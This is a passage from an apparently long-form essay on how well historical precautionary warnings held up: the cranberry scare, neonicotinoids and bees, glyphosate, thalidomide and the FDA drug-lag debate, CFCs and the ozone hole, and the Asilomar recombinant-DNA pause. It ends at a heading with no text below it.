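On 9 November 1959, less than three weeks before Thanksgiving, the US health secretary, Arthur Flemming, announced that some cranberries from Washington and Oregon contained aminotriazole, a weedkiller that caused thyroid tumours in rats. He advised people not to buy cranberries unless they were sure where the berries came from. Shops across the country stopped selling them. Government tests then cleared most of the crop, and growers later received about $10 million in compensation.

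Flemming was right that some growers had sprayed the weedkiller before the harvest, which the rules did not allow. Congress had recently barred any amount of a food additive that causes cancer in animals, and he applied the same reasoning. But the rats had drunk water containing 100 parts per million of aminotriazole for up to two years. Critics calculated that a person would need to eat about 15,000 pounds of the berries a day, for years, to match the dose. Researchers later concluded that the chemical causes tumours in rats by disrupting their thyroid hormones, which takes a large and sustained dose. In 2001 IARC moved it to the group of substances it cannot classify as causing cancer in people.

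By 1959, biologists had watched DDT kill birds and fish outdoors at doses that people actually used, and they knew that it persisted and built up in animals. The only evidence against aminotriazole was tumours in rats, and nobody had evidence of harm at anything like the amounts on the cranberries. Carson missed this difference, and *Silent Spring* defends the cranberry warning on the strength of the rat tumours. She was more reliable about birds, where she had field evidence, than about cancer, where she had to extrapolate from high laboratory doses.

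### Neonicotinoids and the beekeepers

Neonicotinoids are insecticides related to nicotine that attack insects' nerves. They seemed to avoid several faults of earlier insecticides when companies introduced them in the 1990s. They are less poisonous to mammals than organophosphates, and farmers can coat seeds with them instead of spraying whole fields. The growing plant absorbs the chemical and carries it into every part, including the pollen and nectar.

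French farmers began sowing sunflower seeds treated with imidacloprid, the first widely used neonicotinoid, in 1994. That summer beekeepers reported that bees were leaving their hives for the sunflower fields and not coming back, and that honey yields had fallen sharply. They blamed the new seed treatment. The manufacturer, Bayer, replied that the plants contained far too little imidacloprid to kill a bee.

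The standard safety test seemed to support Bayer. Laboratories gave adult honeybees a single dose and counted the deaths over the next few days. About four nanograms (billionths of a gram) of imidacloprid killed half of them. Researchers found roughly two parts per billion in sunflower nectar, so a bee carrying 40 milligrams of nectar held less than a tenth of a nanogram, about a fiftieth of that dose. The test suited sprays, which a bee may meet once in a large amount. It could not show whether small daily doses stopped bees from finding their way home, which would also kill them. It also did not cover wild bees, which have no large colony to absorb the losses.

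France suspended the treatment on sunflowers in 1999 and on maize in 2004, before anyone had good field evidence. In 2012 the French ecologist Mickaël Henry and colleagues fitted 653 honeybees with tiny radio tags and gave some of them a non-lethal dose of thiamethoxam, another neonicotinoid. They estimated that between 10% and 32% of the treated bees failed to return because of the insecticide, with more losses in unfamiliar areas. Critics replied that the bees had received in one dose what they would normally collect over many hours, and that colonies can replace lost workers. These were fair criticisms of any forecast that whole colonies would collapse, but the experiment confirmed that a neonicotinoid could cause the behaviour the beekeepers had described.

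Evidence of harm to wild bees was stronger. Penelope Whitehorn and colleagues in Britain fed bumblebee colonies imidacloprid for two weeks, at levels found in treated crops, then kept them outdoors for six more. Untreated colonies produced about 14 new queens each, while treated ones produced two or fewer. In Sweden, Maj Rundlöf and colleagues (2015) compared eight oilseed rape fields sown with treated seed and eight sown without it. The treated fields had about half as many wild bees, and bumblebee colonies beside them grew more slowly. Honeybee colonies showed no clear effect.

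The largest trial, published in 2017, covered 33 sites in Britain, Germany and Hungary, and Bayer and another manufacturer, Syngenta, paid for most of it. In Hungary, honeybee colonies near rape treated with clothianidin had 24% fewer workers the following spring, but in Germany the researchers found no lasting harm. In all three countries, wild bees reproduced less where their nests contained more neonicotinoid residue. The companies disputed the researchers' conclusions, and the honeybee results can be interpreted in more than one way. Local conditions such as disease and the supply of other flowers probably affect how well a colony copes.

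In 2013 the European Union restricted three neonicotinoids on crops that attract bees, and in 2018 it banned all outdoor use of them. Governments then granted many emergency exemptions, especially for sugar beet, until the EU's top court ruled in 2023 that these could not cover treated seeds. Since March 2026 the EU has also applied its lowest residue limits for two of the three to food, including imports, to protect pollinators abroad. A fourth neonicotinoid, acetamiprid, remains legal in the EU but not in France. A 2025 French law to bring it back drew a petition with more than two million signatures before the constitutional court struck down that part of the law. Farmers in most of the United States can still plant treated seed, although New York and Vermont have passed laws that will prohibit some of it starting in 2029.

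The beekeepers were right that the seed coating could harm bees in ways the official test would miss. Their claim that it caused most of their losses is less certain. Parasitic mites and viruses were also killing French colonies, and honey yields did not quickly recover after 1999. But farmers were still using similar insecticides on other crops, so the lack of recovery does not rule out imidacloprid as a cause.

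### Glyphosate

Whether glyphosate causes cancer is still disputed. It is the world's most widely used weedkiller, and farmers often spray it on crops genetically modified to survive it. In 2015 IARC classed it as probably carcinogenic to humans, while the EPA and the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. They differ partly because IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at all, and regulators assess whether it does so at likely exposures. In 2018 a study of more than 54,000 American pesticide users found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A year later another team pooled the research and estimated that the most heavily exposed people had a 41% higher risk of the disease. In late 2025 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted an influential review from 2000 that had concluded that glyphosate was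 safe. Documents from lawsuits suggested that employees of Monsanto, which made the weedkiller, had helped to write the review without acknowledgement, and its conclusions on cancer rested on the company's unpublished studies. The retraction is good reason to discount that review and to look harder at who paid for the others, but it is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer. The large study of pesticide users, which was publicly funded, remains the best reason to think that any risk is small.

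## Thalidomide and the cost of slow drug approval

Governments restricted DDT and neonicotinoids only after farmers had used them for years. American law, by contrast, required companies to clear new medicines with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. That is why the most famous case of caution about a drug, the FDA's delay of thalidomide, involved almost no public opposition. Thalidomide was a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects, but during the delay hardly anyone outside the agency and the drug's makers knew there was a dispute.

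### The application

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 under the name Contergan. Doctors prescribed it for insomnia, anxiety and morning sickness. According to *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia*, the advertising presented it as safer than other sedatives and deliberately gave the impression that pregnant women could take it.

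The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide in the United States on 12 September 1960. Warsh (2018) writes that the FDA considered the application routine and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey. She was a physician and pharmacologist who had started work that August. In a personal history published by the FDA, Kelsey recalled that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be very easy.

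If the FDA did not object to a drug application within 60 days, approval was automatic. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that only seven full-time and four part-time staff reviewed every application. Reviewers could ask for evidence that a drug was safe, but not proof that it worked.

All three people who reviewed Merrell's submission found gaps. The chemist, Lee Geismar, who could read German, caught mistakes in the translated studies. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed very little of the drug by mouth, so the fact that they survived large doses was weak evidence that it was safe. Kelsey found that most of the thirty or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. Her husband, also a pharmacologist, objected to the claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose. "No other substance can make that claim," he wrote, according to UChicago Medicine's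 *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. On 10 November, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, Kelsey told Merrell that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period.

At this point she believed only that Merrell had failed to show thalidomide was safe, not that it was dangerous, so she had not yet given a warning in the sense used here.

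### Nerve damage

On 31 December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* printed a letter from a doctor, Leslie Florence, about patients of his who had taken thalidomide for eight months to two years. As *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* summarises the letter, they had abnormal sensations in the feet and then the hands, cold toes, leg cramps and sometimes unsteadiness, and they improved after stopping the drug. Kelsey read the letter about a month later, when the delayed issue arrived. She had not expected this side effect from a simple sleeping pill.

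Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also read the letter, but in several phone calls he did not mention it until Kelsey asked. He went to Europe to investigate and reported that the problem was not particularly serious and might come from a poor diet. Kelsey never saw the diet explanation in the medical literature. The company called the evidence "inconclusive", according to Hektoen International (2017). But European labels already warned of nerve damage, which was the main reason Germany had ended sales without a prescription. In May 1961 Kelsey wrote to Murray that Merrell had apparently known of the problem without having "forthrightly disclosed" it. The FDA later investigated whether the company had been negligent but could not establish that it had.

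Grünenthal was not forthcoming either. After German doctors voiced doubts about thalidomide in *Der Spiegel* in August 1961, the company sent doctors more advertising, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2012).

Nerve damage in adults led Kelsey to ask about thalidomide's effects in pregnancy. Doctors had recently learned that fetuses and newborns could not break down some drugs the way adults do. The antibiotic chloramphenicol had proved especially toxic to small babies, and hormones given to prevent miscarriage had partly masculinised some girls. Kelsey had also studied how embryos handle quinine. She reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves, it might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine months.

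Merrell had only one study in pregnant women, all of them late in pregnancy, and was unwilling to do another. Murray argued that with so many people taking the drug, someone would have noticed any problem. In September 1961 the company brought its clinical investigators to a meeting with the FDA, where they criticised the agency for obstruction. The criticism stopped when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy and nobody had the data.

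### How doctors found the cause

Two German doctors described an unusual malformation in 1960, and by 1961 clinics in many places were seeing more of it. Some babies had hands or feet attached almost directly to the body, a condition called phocomelia. Others had no arms, or had damaged hearts, ears or eyes.

Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, visited affected families for months without finding anything they had in common. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* dates the breakthrough to 11 November 1961, when the mother of a girl born without arms mentioned that she had taken Contergan. Lenz went back to other families and repeatedly heard the same answer. Within days he was urging Grünenthal to withdraw the drug, which it did at the end of the month.

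Lenz and Knapp (1962) reported in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* that 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg had these malformations, that other kinds had not increased, and that most of the affected children's mothers had taken thalidomide. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had independently reached the same conclusion. He wrote in a letter to *The Lancet* in December 1961 that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug had severe abnormalities, compared with a usual rate of about 1.5% for all abnormalities.

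One German researcher had come close to finding the cause earlier. He had written to American hospitals to ask whether they were seeing such births, and only one city, Cincinnati, reported any. He ruled out thalidomide because he had been misled into thinking it was on sale throughout the United States. Merrell was based in Cincinnati, and doctors there had been handing out samples.

Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in over 10,000 children worldwide, according to Vargesson's *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (2015). WETA counts more than 2,500 of them in Germany. The FDA found 17 in the United States. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) traces ten of these to tablets that Merrell had distributed to doctors as an "experimental" drug, which the law allowed. Merrell had given over 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 doctors, and some 20,000 patients had taken them. In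 the other seven cases, the mothers had obtained the drug abroad. Kelsey thought the FDA's total was probably incomplete, and it excludes miscarriages and stillbirths.

At Hamburg's rate, about 7,000 of the roughly 4.2 million children born in the United States each year would have been affected. That estimate is probably too high, because Germans took unusually large amounts of thalidomide, but the delay prevented a disaster.

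### Foresight and luck

Kelsey said news of the birth defects left her "very surprised". She had wanted to rule out harm to the fetus but had not been thinking of missing arms or legs, and she described her objections as largely theoretical.

Her inference was broadly right, but she was worried about months of exposure, when a few doses in the early weeks of pregnancy could be enough. *Thalidomide and neurotrophism* argues that the limb defects themselves result from nerve damage in the embryo, which would make her reasoning better than she knew. Most recent research instead points to thalidomide causing cells to destroy a protein that embryos need for limb growth. Under either explanation, she had a reason for her concern and correctly identified who would be harmed, so her inference was more than a lucky guess, though much less than a prediction of what happened.

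The timing depended more on luck. Kelsey thought Merrell had sent in a poor application because it expected no difficulty. A better one might have been approved in November 1960, before Florence's letter appeared. The FDA was also prepared to approve the drug with warnings. Merrell had agreed to warn on the label about nerve damage and the drug's unknown effects in pregnancy, and the two sides were still arguing over the details when the news came from Germany. If they had settled sooner, thalidomide could have gone on sale with a label telling pregnant women to avoid it, but many women do not yet know they are pregnant in the weeks when it does the most damage.

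Proper testing could have made the outcome depend less on luck. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, nobody tested the drug on pregnant animals before giving it to patients, and researchers produced fetal damage in the laboratory soon after its withdrawal. The results of earlier tests would have depended on the species, since rabbits are sensitive to thalidomide and rats are largely resistant.

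### The 1962 law

Senator Estes Kefauver had tried for years to tighten the drug laws. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story, and within months Congress unanimously passed Kefauver's bill. Under the Kefauver-Harris amendments, companies had to show the FDA their plans before testing a drug on people, and doctors had to obtain patients' consent. Companies also had to use "adequate and well-controlled investigations" to prove that a drug worked.

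The last requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Wardell and Lasagna go further in their 1975 critique, *Regulation and Drug Development*, arguing that the new rules would not have prevented such a tragedy. That is too sweeping, because control over testing would have made it much harder to give tablets to 1,200 doctors who barely kept records. But they are right that Congress used a failure of safety testing to justify a much broader law.

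The law made approval slower and more expensive. Seidman cites one company whose 1958 application for a new drug ran to 430 pages, and whose application for an anaesthetic ten years later ran to more than 72,000. If useful drugs arrived late as a result, people who needed them suffered or died. This is the strongest objection to treating thalidomide as a model for caution in general.

### Peltzman's estimate

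In 1973 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman tried to work out whether the law had helped or hurt patients overall. A Stanford University course handout reproduces his count of new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active substance nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

That fall would be welcome if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman tested this by comparing demand for new drugs just after launch with demand four years later. He reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, sales should have dropped as doctors learned the truth. He found little difference, before or after 1962, and concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. Seidman reports that, by Peltzman's estimates, the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300–400 million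 through fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition.

Peltzman's test of waste is the weakest step in his argument. It assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works, which is often impossible without a controlled trial. DES, for example, stayed in use for years after failing in trials. Steady sales are therefore poor evidence of a drug's worth. His critics in the Senate made a similar point in 1973 and demanded that he name a single valuable drug that Americans lacked.

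The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed in 22 years. Peltzman had allowed for the earlier trend by modelling how innovation responded to demand. He answered that the agency's idea of an important drug was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list did show a significant fall. On safety, he compared occasional disasters with the harm from delaying major advances. He calculated that a two-year delay in introducing the first effective tuberculosis drugs would have led to 13,000 more American deaths. But he did not find that the law had delayed any advance on that scale. An economist advising a government review panel thought the available evidence was too weak for firm conclusions about the law's overall effect, which seems right.

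### Wardell's comparison

Any comparison of the years before and after 1962 has another problem. Thalidomide frightened drug companies and doctors everywhere, so innovation might have slowed without a new law. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, partly avoided this by comparing the United States with Britain, which had experienced the same disaster but adopted looser rules. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, covered the decade from 1962 to 1971. The 180 drugs he compared divide as follows:

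| Where the drug was on sale by the end of 1971 | Number of drugs | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| Britain only | 77 | |
| United States only | 21 | |
| Both, Britain first | 43 | 2.8 years |
| Both, United States first | 25 | 2.4 years |
| Both, same year | 14 | |

The gap was widest for heart, lung, stomach and antibacterial drugs, and small for cancer drugs. Having more drugs is not necessarily better, so Wardell also reviewed the medical evidence and surveyed British specialists. The specialists thought only a third of asthma patients taking two of the newer drugs would be unaffected if both became unavailable. Wardell acknowledged that these were opinions, and they came from doctors who had chosen to prescribe the drugs.

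His most striking figure concerns sleeping pills. Britain approved nitrazepam, which is much less dangerous in overdose than barbiturates, about five years before the United States approved anything similar. Wardell and Lasagna estimate that sedatives and sleeping pills accidentally killed at least 3,700 Americans in those years, and that a safer pill would have prevented a third of the deaths, or about 1,200. They took that share from New Zealand, where nitrazepam made up a third of prescriptions for sleeping pills by 1971. The estimate is generous, because it assumes that Americans would have switched as readily as New Zealanders and that those at risk of an overdose would have been among them. Still, safety in overdose was a real benefit, and Merrell had claimed it for thalidomide in 1961, when it told Kelsey that nobody could commit suicide with the drug.

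In 1973 the FDA told the Senate that Americans could get treatment as good as any in the world. A year later the head of its drugs bureau withdrew that statement and said the legal standards made some lag inevitable. Another cause, according to Seidman's sources in the agency, was an official who distrusted drug companies and had enough power to block heart drugs; the FDA approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. Wardell testified in 1974 that the agency had since improved markedly.

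One of Wardell's examples, a heart drug called practolol that was available in Britain but not in the United States, was later found to injure patients' eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen. By 1976 its maker had withdrawn the tablets. Wardell had argued that Britain could safely approve drugs earlier because it monitored them better after they went on sale, but specialists noticed this harm before the monitoring scheme detected it. His case is stronger for propranolol, a related drug. It was already on sale in the United States, but the FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973, years after British doctors had begun using it for that condition.

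The lag lasted well beyond the 1970s. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that the United States was still 1.9 years behind Britain on average, though the numbers of drugs available in only one of the two countries had become much closer, at 70 and 54. From 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Since then the United States has often been the first country to approve a new drug, while still requiring proof that it works. Much of the delay had evidently come from a shortage of staff rather than the standard of proof.

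### When missing evidence justifies delay

Drug regulators have reason to be slow because they are blamed more for missing a real danger than for acting on a false alarm, which isn't true of most warnings. A child harmed by an approved drug can appear before Congress, but nobody can identify the patient who would have lived if a drug had been approved sooner. In the 1970s the FDA's commissioner said the agency could not find one congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug.

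Kelsey could infer little about thalidomide from poor evidence alone, since the quality of many applications shocked her and most of the drugs in them presumably did no great harm. The nerve damage was more informative because it was an unexpected injury in people taking ordinary doses, and Merrell had kept quiet about it. It also raised a specific question about safety in pregnancy, which Merrell could have begun to answer with case histories of women who had taken the drug throughout pregnancy. Americans gave up very little by waiting while the company declined to look, since they had other sleeping pills.

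Delaying a drug's approval is useful only if someone is learning more about its effects in the meantime. The evidence that thalidomide harmed fetuses came from families in Germany and Australia, where the drug was already on sale. If every country had waited as the United States did and nobody had tested thalidomide on pregnant animals, doctors in 1962 would have known no more about its effects on the fetus than they did in 1960.

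The same gap in evidence would not justify the same delay for a drug that treats a fatal disease. An FDA lawyer told Seidman in the 1970s that if "thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market today". In 1998 the agency approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, with strict rules on pregnancy tests and contraception.

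## Two warnings of 1974: CFCs and recombinant DNA

Frances Kelsey already knew that thalidomide had damaged some patients' nerves when she asked whether it was safe in pregnancy. By contrast, two warnings that American scientists published in the summer of 1974 were based on theory, before anyone had been harmed. On 28 June the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Four weeks later eleven biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues everywhere to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The chemists were right, but the bacteria that worried the biologists proved about as harmless as other laboratory bacteria.

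### A safe refrigerant

Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. Around 1930 Thomas Midgley, who had earlier put lead in petrol, introduced CFCs as a replacement. They were neither flammable nor poisonous, which Midgley demonstrated to an audience of chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle. CFCs met no real opposition. By 1938 the CFCs sold as Freon had 15% of the refrigerant market, and by 1968 Americans were buying 2.3 billion CFC aerosol cans a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

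In the early 1970s the British chemist James Lovelock found traces of CFCs in the air wherever he looked, even over the remote Atlantic. He wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. This was true for anyone breathing them, because the more common of the two main CFCs made up about one part in ten billion of the air.

### From spray can to stratosphere

Molina and Rowland asked where the gas eventually went. The amount in the air roughly matched the total industry had ever made, so nothing near the ground seemed to be removing it. CFCs do not react with other gases in the lower air, rain does not wash them out, and the sunlight that reaches the ground cannot break them up.

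They therefore drift slowly upwards. Between about 20 and 40 kilometres up, they meet short-wave ultraviolet light that the air below filters out. It splits off a chlorine atom, which then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃). In the second, the resulting chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine, which can then react with more ozone. Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, and one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a more stable compound and sinks back to the lower air.

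Chemists already took this kind of cycle seriously. IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) recounts that Paul Crutzen and others warned in the early 1970s that nitrogen compounds from human activities could destroy ozone in a similar way. Much of the worry was about supersonic airliners. One forecast put the ozone loss from nitric oxide released by high-flying aircraft at 6%. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFC production at the 1972 rate would eventually release chlorine as fast as aircraft would release nitric oxide in that forecast. The chlorine cycle also ran faster than the nitric oxide cycle.

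Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, and that even constant production would raise their concentration to 10 to 30 times the existing level. The gas also takes years to rise high enough to break up. If governments waited until they could measure a loss of ozone, the loss would keep growing for some time after production stopped, and recovery could take most of a century.

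The two chemists admitted that their calculations covered only reactions between gases, a gap that later proved important. They had left out reactions on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere because almost nobody knew what chlorine compounds did there.

### The industry's replies

Manufacturers answered that nobody had observed any loss of ozone. This was correct, but natural variation would have made a small loss very hard to see. *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (Rowland, 2006) plots monthly averages for four stations, which show how much ozone varies with season and latitude. Du Pont, the largest producer, promised in 1974 to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a threat to health. Robert Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded petrol, with the same weakness.

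Some defenders of CFCs pointed to volcanoes, which emit large amounts of chlorine. But most volcanic chlorine is in compounds that dissolve in water, so rain removes much of it before it reaches the stratosphere. Other defenders accused Rowland of working for the KGB.

A more reasonable objection was that the theory depended on reactions nobody had observed in the stratosphere. In 1975 balloon measurements showed that CFCs became scarcer with height, much as Molina and Rowland had predicted, and in 1976 instruments detected chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. Within about two years, scientists had confirmed the main steps of the argument except the loss of ozone itself.

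Many American shoppers switched to pump sprays, roll-on deodorants and cans with other propellants before these results came in. They couldn't check the chemistry, but they lost little by switching. In 1975 the manufacturer SC Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs. Federal agencies announced a ban on nearly all CFC aerosols in 1977, and it took effect in 1978. The European Community chose a voluntary limit on production in 1979, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*.

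Meanwhile, the official forecasts kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of the eventual loss of ozone if CFC emissions continued at roughly the current rate:

| Year of report | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7%, with a range of 2–20% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates moved because chemists kept finding new reactions and measuring known ones more accurately. One important reaction proved much faster than they had assumed, which raised the predicted loss in 1979. As the forecasts fell again, pressure for further limits weakened. Du Pont had cut back its search for substitutes, and growing use in refrigeration, foam and solvents was replacing the lost aerosol sales. By 1984 a well-informed reader could reasonably have thought the danger was real but small.

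### The hole over Antarctica

On 16 May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring. Modern Building Services' *Scientist whose work led to phase out of CFCs dies* puts the thinning at nearly 50%. The team had detected it with a type of ground instrument designed in the 1920s. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as possible errors, and NASA scientists were still checking them when Farman published.

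Modellers had missed the hole because it depended on reactions of the kind Molina and Rowland had left out. In the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere gets cold enough for thin clouds to form. Chlorine compounds that are otherwise fairly harmless react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. Sunlight returns in spring and splits the gas into atoms, which destroy ozone through a different cycle that does not need free oxygen atoms.

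Susan Solomon, an American atmospheric chemist, and her colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986. Other scientists thought that changing winds or solar activity might explain the ozone hole. In August and September 1987, researchers flew instruments into the hole and found that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide rose, a pattern that winds alone would not produce.

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had finished analysing those flights, and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later recalled that the threat had been "theorized, derided, hotly debated, and ultimately proven true". In March 1988, after an international panel had linked CFCs to ozone loss, Du Pont announced that it would stop making them, nearly fourteen years after its promise. In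 1990 the treaty's members agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman credited "good fortune rather than good judgement" for the prospect of ending the problem with nobody dead or harmed. In 2001, however, the European Environment Agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the next 50 years as children grew up with more ultraviolet light. The agency's view is more plausible, because ozone had also thinned by a few per cent over populated regions. The harm would have been far worse without a treaty. In 2009 NASA's Paul Newman and colleagues calculated that if CFC production had grown by 3% a year, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Scientists now expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover around then.

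Molina and Rowland had identified the right cause and time scale, but they did not foresee where the worst damage would occur. Many people had treated the uncertainty in the forecasts as a reason to wait, but the ozone loss in Antarctica turned out to be more than ten times as large as the official global forecast of 1984.

### An experiment at Stanford

By the early 1970s, biologists could use enzymes to cut DNA and join pieces from different species. They could attach a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and put the plasmid into *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium. The bacteria then made billions of copies of the gene.

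In December 1970, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg's student Janet Mertz began building a plasmid to carry DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some rodents, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was alarmed because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that Berg paused the work because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. He also knew that many biochemists entering the field thought of viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions.

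In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues feared that *E. coli* might pass such genes to other bacteria and spread them through human and animal populations. They described the risk as "potential rather than demonstrated" and asked for experiments to measure it.

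Several signatories were giving up their own most promising research. Scientists everywhere observed the pause, some grudgingly. The Swiss biologist Charles Weissmann said one colleague had complained that the Americans were creating a "closed shop", in which they could exploit their early results while everyone else waited. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) quote him in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* and document a widespread European fear of falling behind.

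### Asilomar and Cambridge

About 150 scientists met for several days in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most work could resume if precautions matched the estimated risk. It set out four levels of containment. The lowest required laboratory coats and banned eating at the bench, while the highest required airlocks and showers on the way out. It also proposed using weakened bacteria that could not survive outdoors. Some experiments remained off limits, including those with the genes of dangerous microbes or toxins. The organisers added that many of the hazards might prove smaller or less likely than they suspected.

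Few of those present knew much about infectious disease, which was a serious weakness because the warning was mainly about infection. John Tooze, an official of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) who attended, said a year later that most participants had been "more or less totally ignorant" of how *E. coli* causes illness.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued detailed rules in the summer of 1976. Under the second of three levels of biological protection, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned against letting the NIH regulate the field. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, spent a third to a half of his working hours on the dispute for two years, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant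 DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

The dispute reached local politics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory with the second-highest level of containment. Some of Harvard's own scientists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held crowded public hearings, and in July 1976 the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier work for three months, then later extended the suspension. The council appointed a review board of residents, among them a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. After hearing evidence from both sides for months, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with some extra safeguards, such as monitoring laboratory workers' health. The council made the recommendations city law in February 1977.

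Critics reasonably objected to who was judging the risk. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* argued that researchers whose careers depended on rapid discoveries would weigh benefits and dangers differently from most working people. But the same scientists had raised the alarm somewhat against their own interests, so self-interest plainly did not decide everything they said. The Cambridge board let people without that interest question the scientists, and it reached a position close to the scientists' own.

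### Testing the feared bacteria

The altered bacteria could cause the feared harm only if they survived in people or passed their new genes to bacteria that could survive there. In 1975 two British researchers reported that when volunteers swallowed large numbers of *E. coli* K-12, the weakened strain most laboratories used, it usually disappeared from the gut within days. Infectious disease specialists who met in 1977 agreed that adding a piece of foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ, because the ability to cause disease normally depends on many traits working together.

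The most direct test concerned the tumour viruses that had worried Pollack. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues at the NIH chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily but does not infect people. They put its complete DNA into K-12, gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or by injection, and looked for antibodies, which would reveal even a mild infection. They also injected mice with recombinant DNA extracted from the bacteria.

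None of the mice that received live bacteria carrying the plasmid became infected, according to results published in 1979. Purified plasmid DNA infected mice only when the researchers first cut the viral DNA free. In a related experiment with a virus that infects bacteria, injected material containing two adjoining copies of polyoma DNA infected some mice, though far less readily than polyoma itself. Critics noted that this was a new route of infection and that the team had tested only one animal virus. Even so, cloning had made the virus much less dangerous than the natural version, which laboratories already handled.

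EMBO ran its own test on mouse cells. Cassata and de Chadarevian report that none of the recombinant molecules was as infective as polyoma DNA alone, and most were much less so. EMBO's committee wanted these experiments partly to loosen the rules, which is a reason to read its conclusions carefully. But the American results supported the same conclusion, and the test could have embarrassed EMBO if the molecules had proved highly infective.

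The rules slowed research into the risks. Cloning tumour viruses required the strictest containment, so researchers had to wait for suitable laboratories. Time's *DOOMSDAY* described one of them, a sealed white trailer behind a barbed-wire fence at the NIH, where "worst case" experiments were due to begin that summer. Fredrickson wrote in his memoir that the Asilomar restrictions had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

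Virologists meeting at Ascot, England, in January 1978 concluded that cloned viral DNA was no more dangerous than the virus it came from, and usually less so. The NIH relaxed its rules that December, before the polyoma results were published, and shifted the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg had built a containment laboratory, estimated at the planning stage to cost about two million dollars. By November 1980 nobody had asked to use it at the highest security level, though it was crowded with researchers doing less hazardous work.

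### What a reader could have known in 1974

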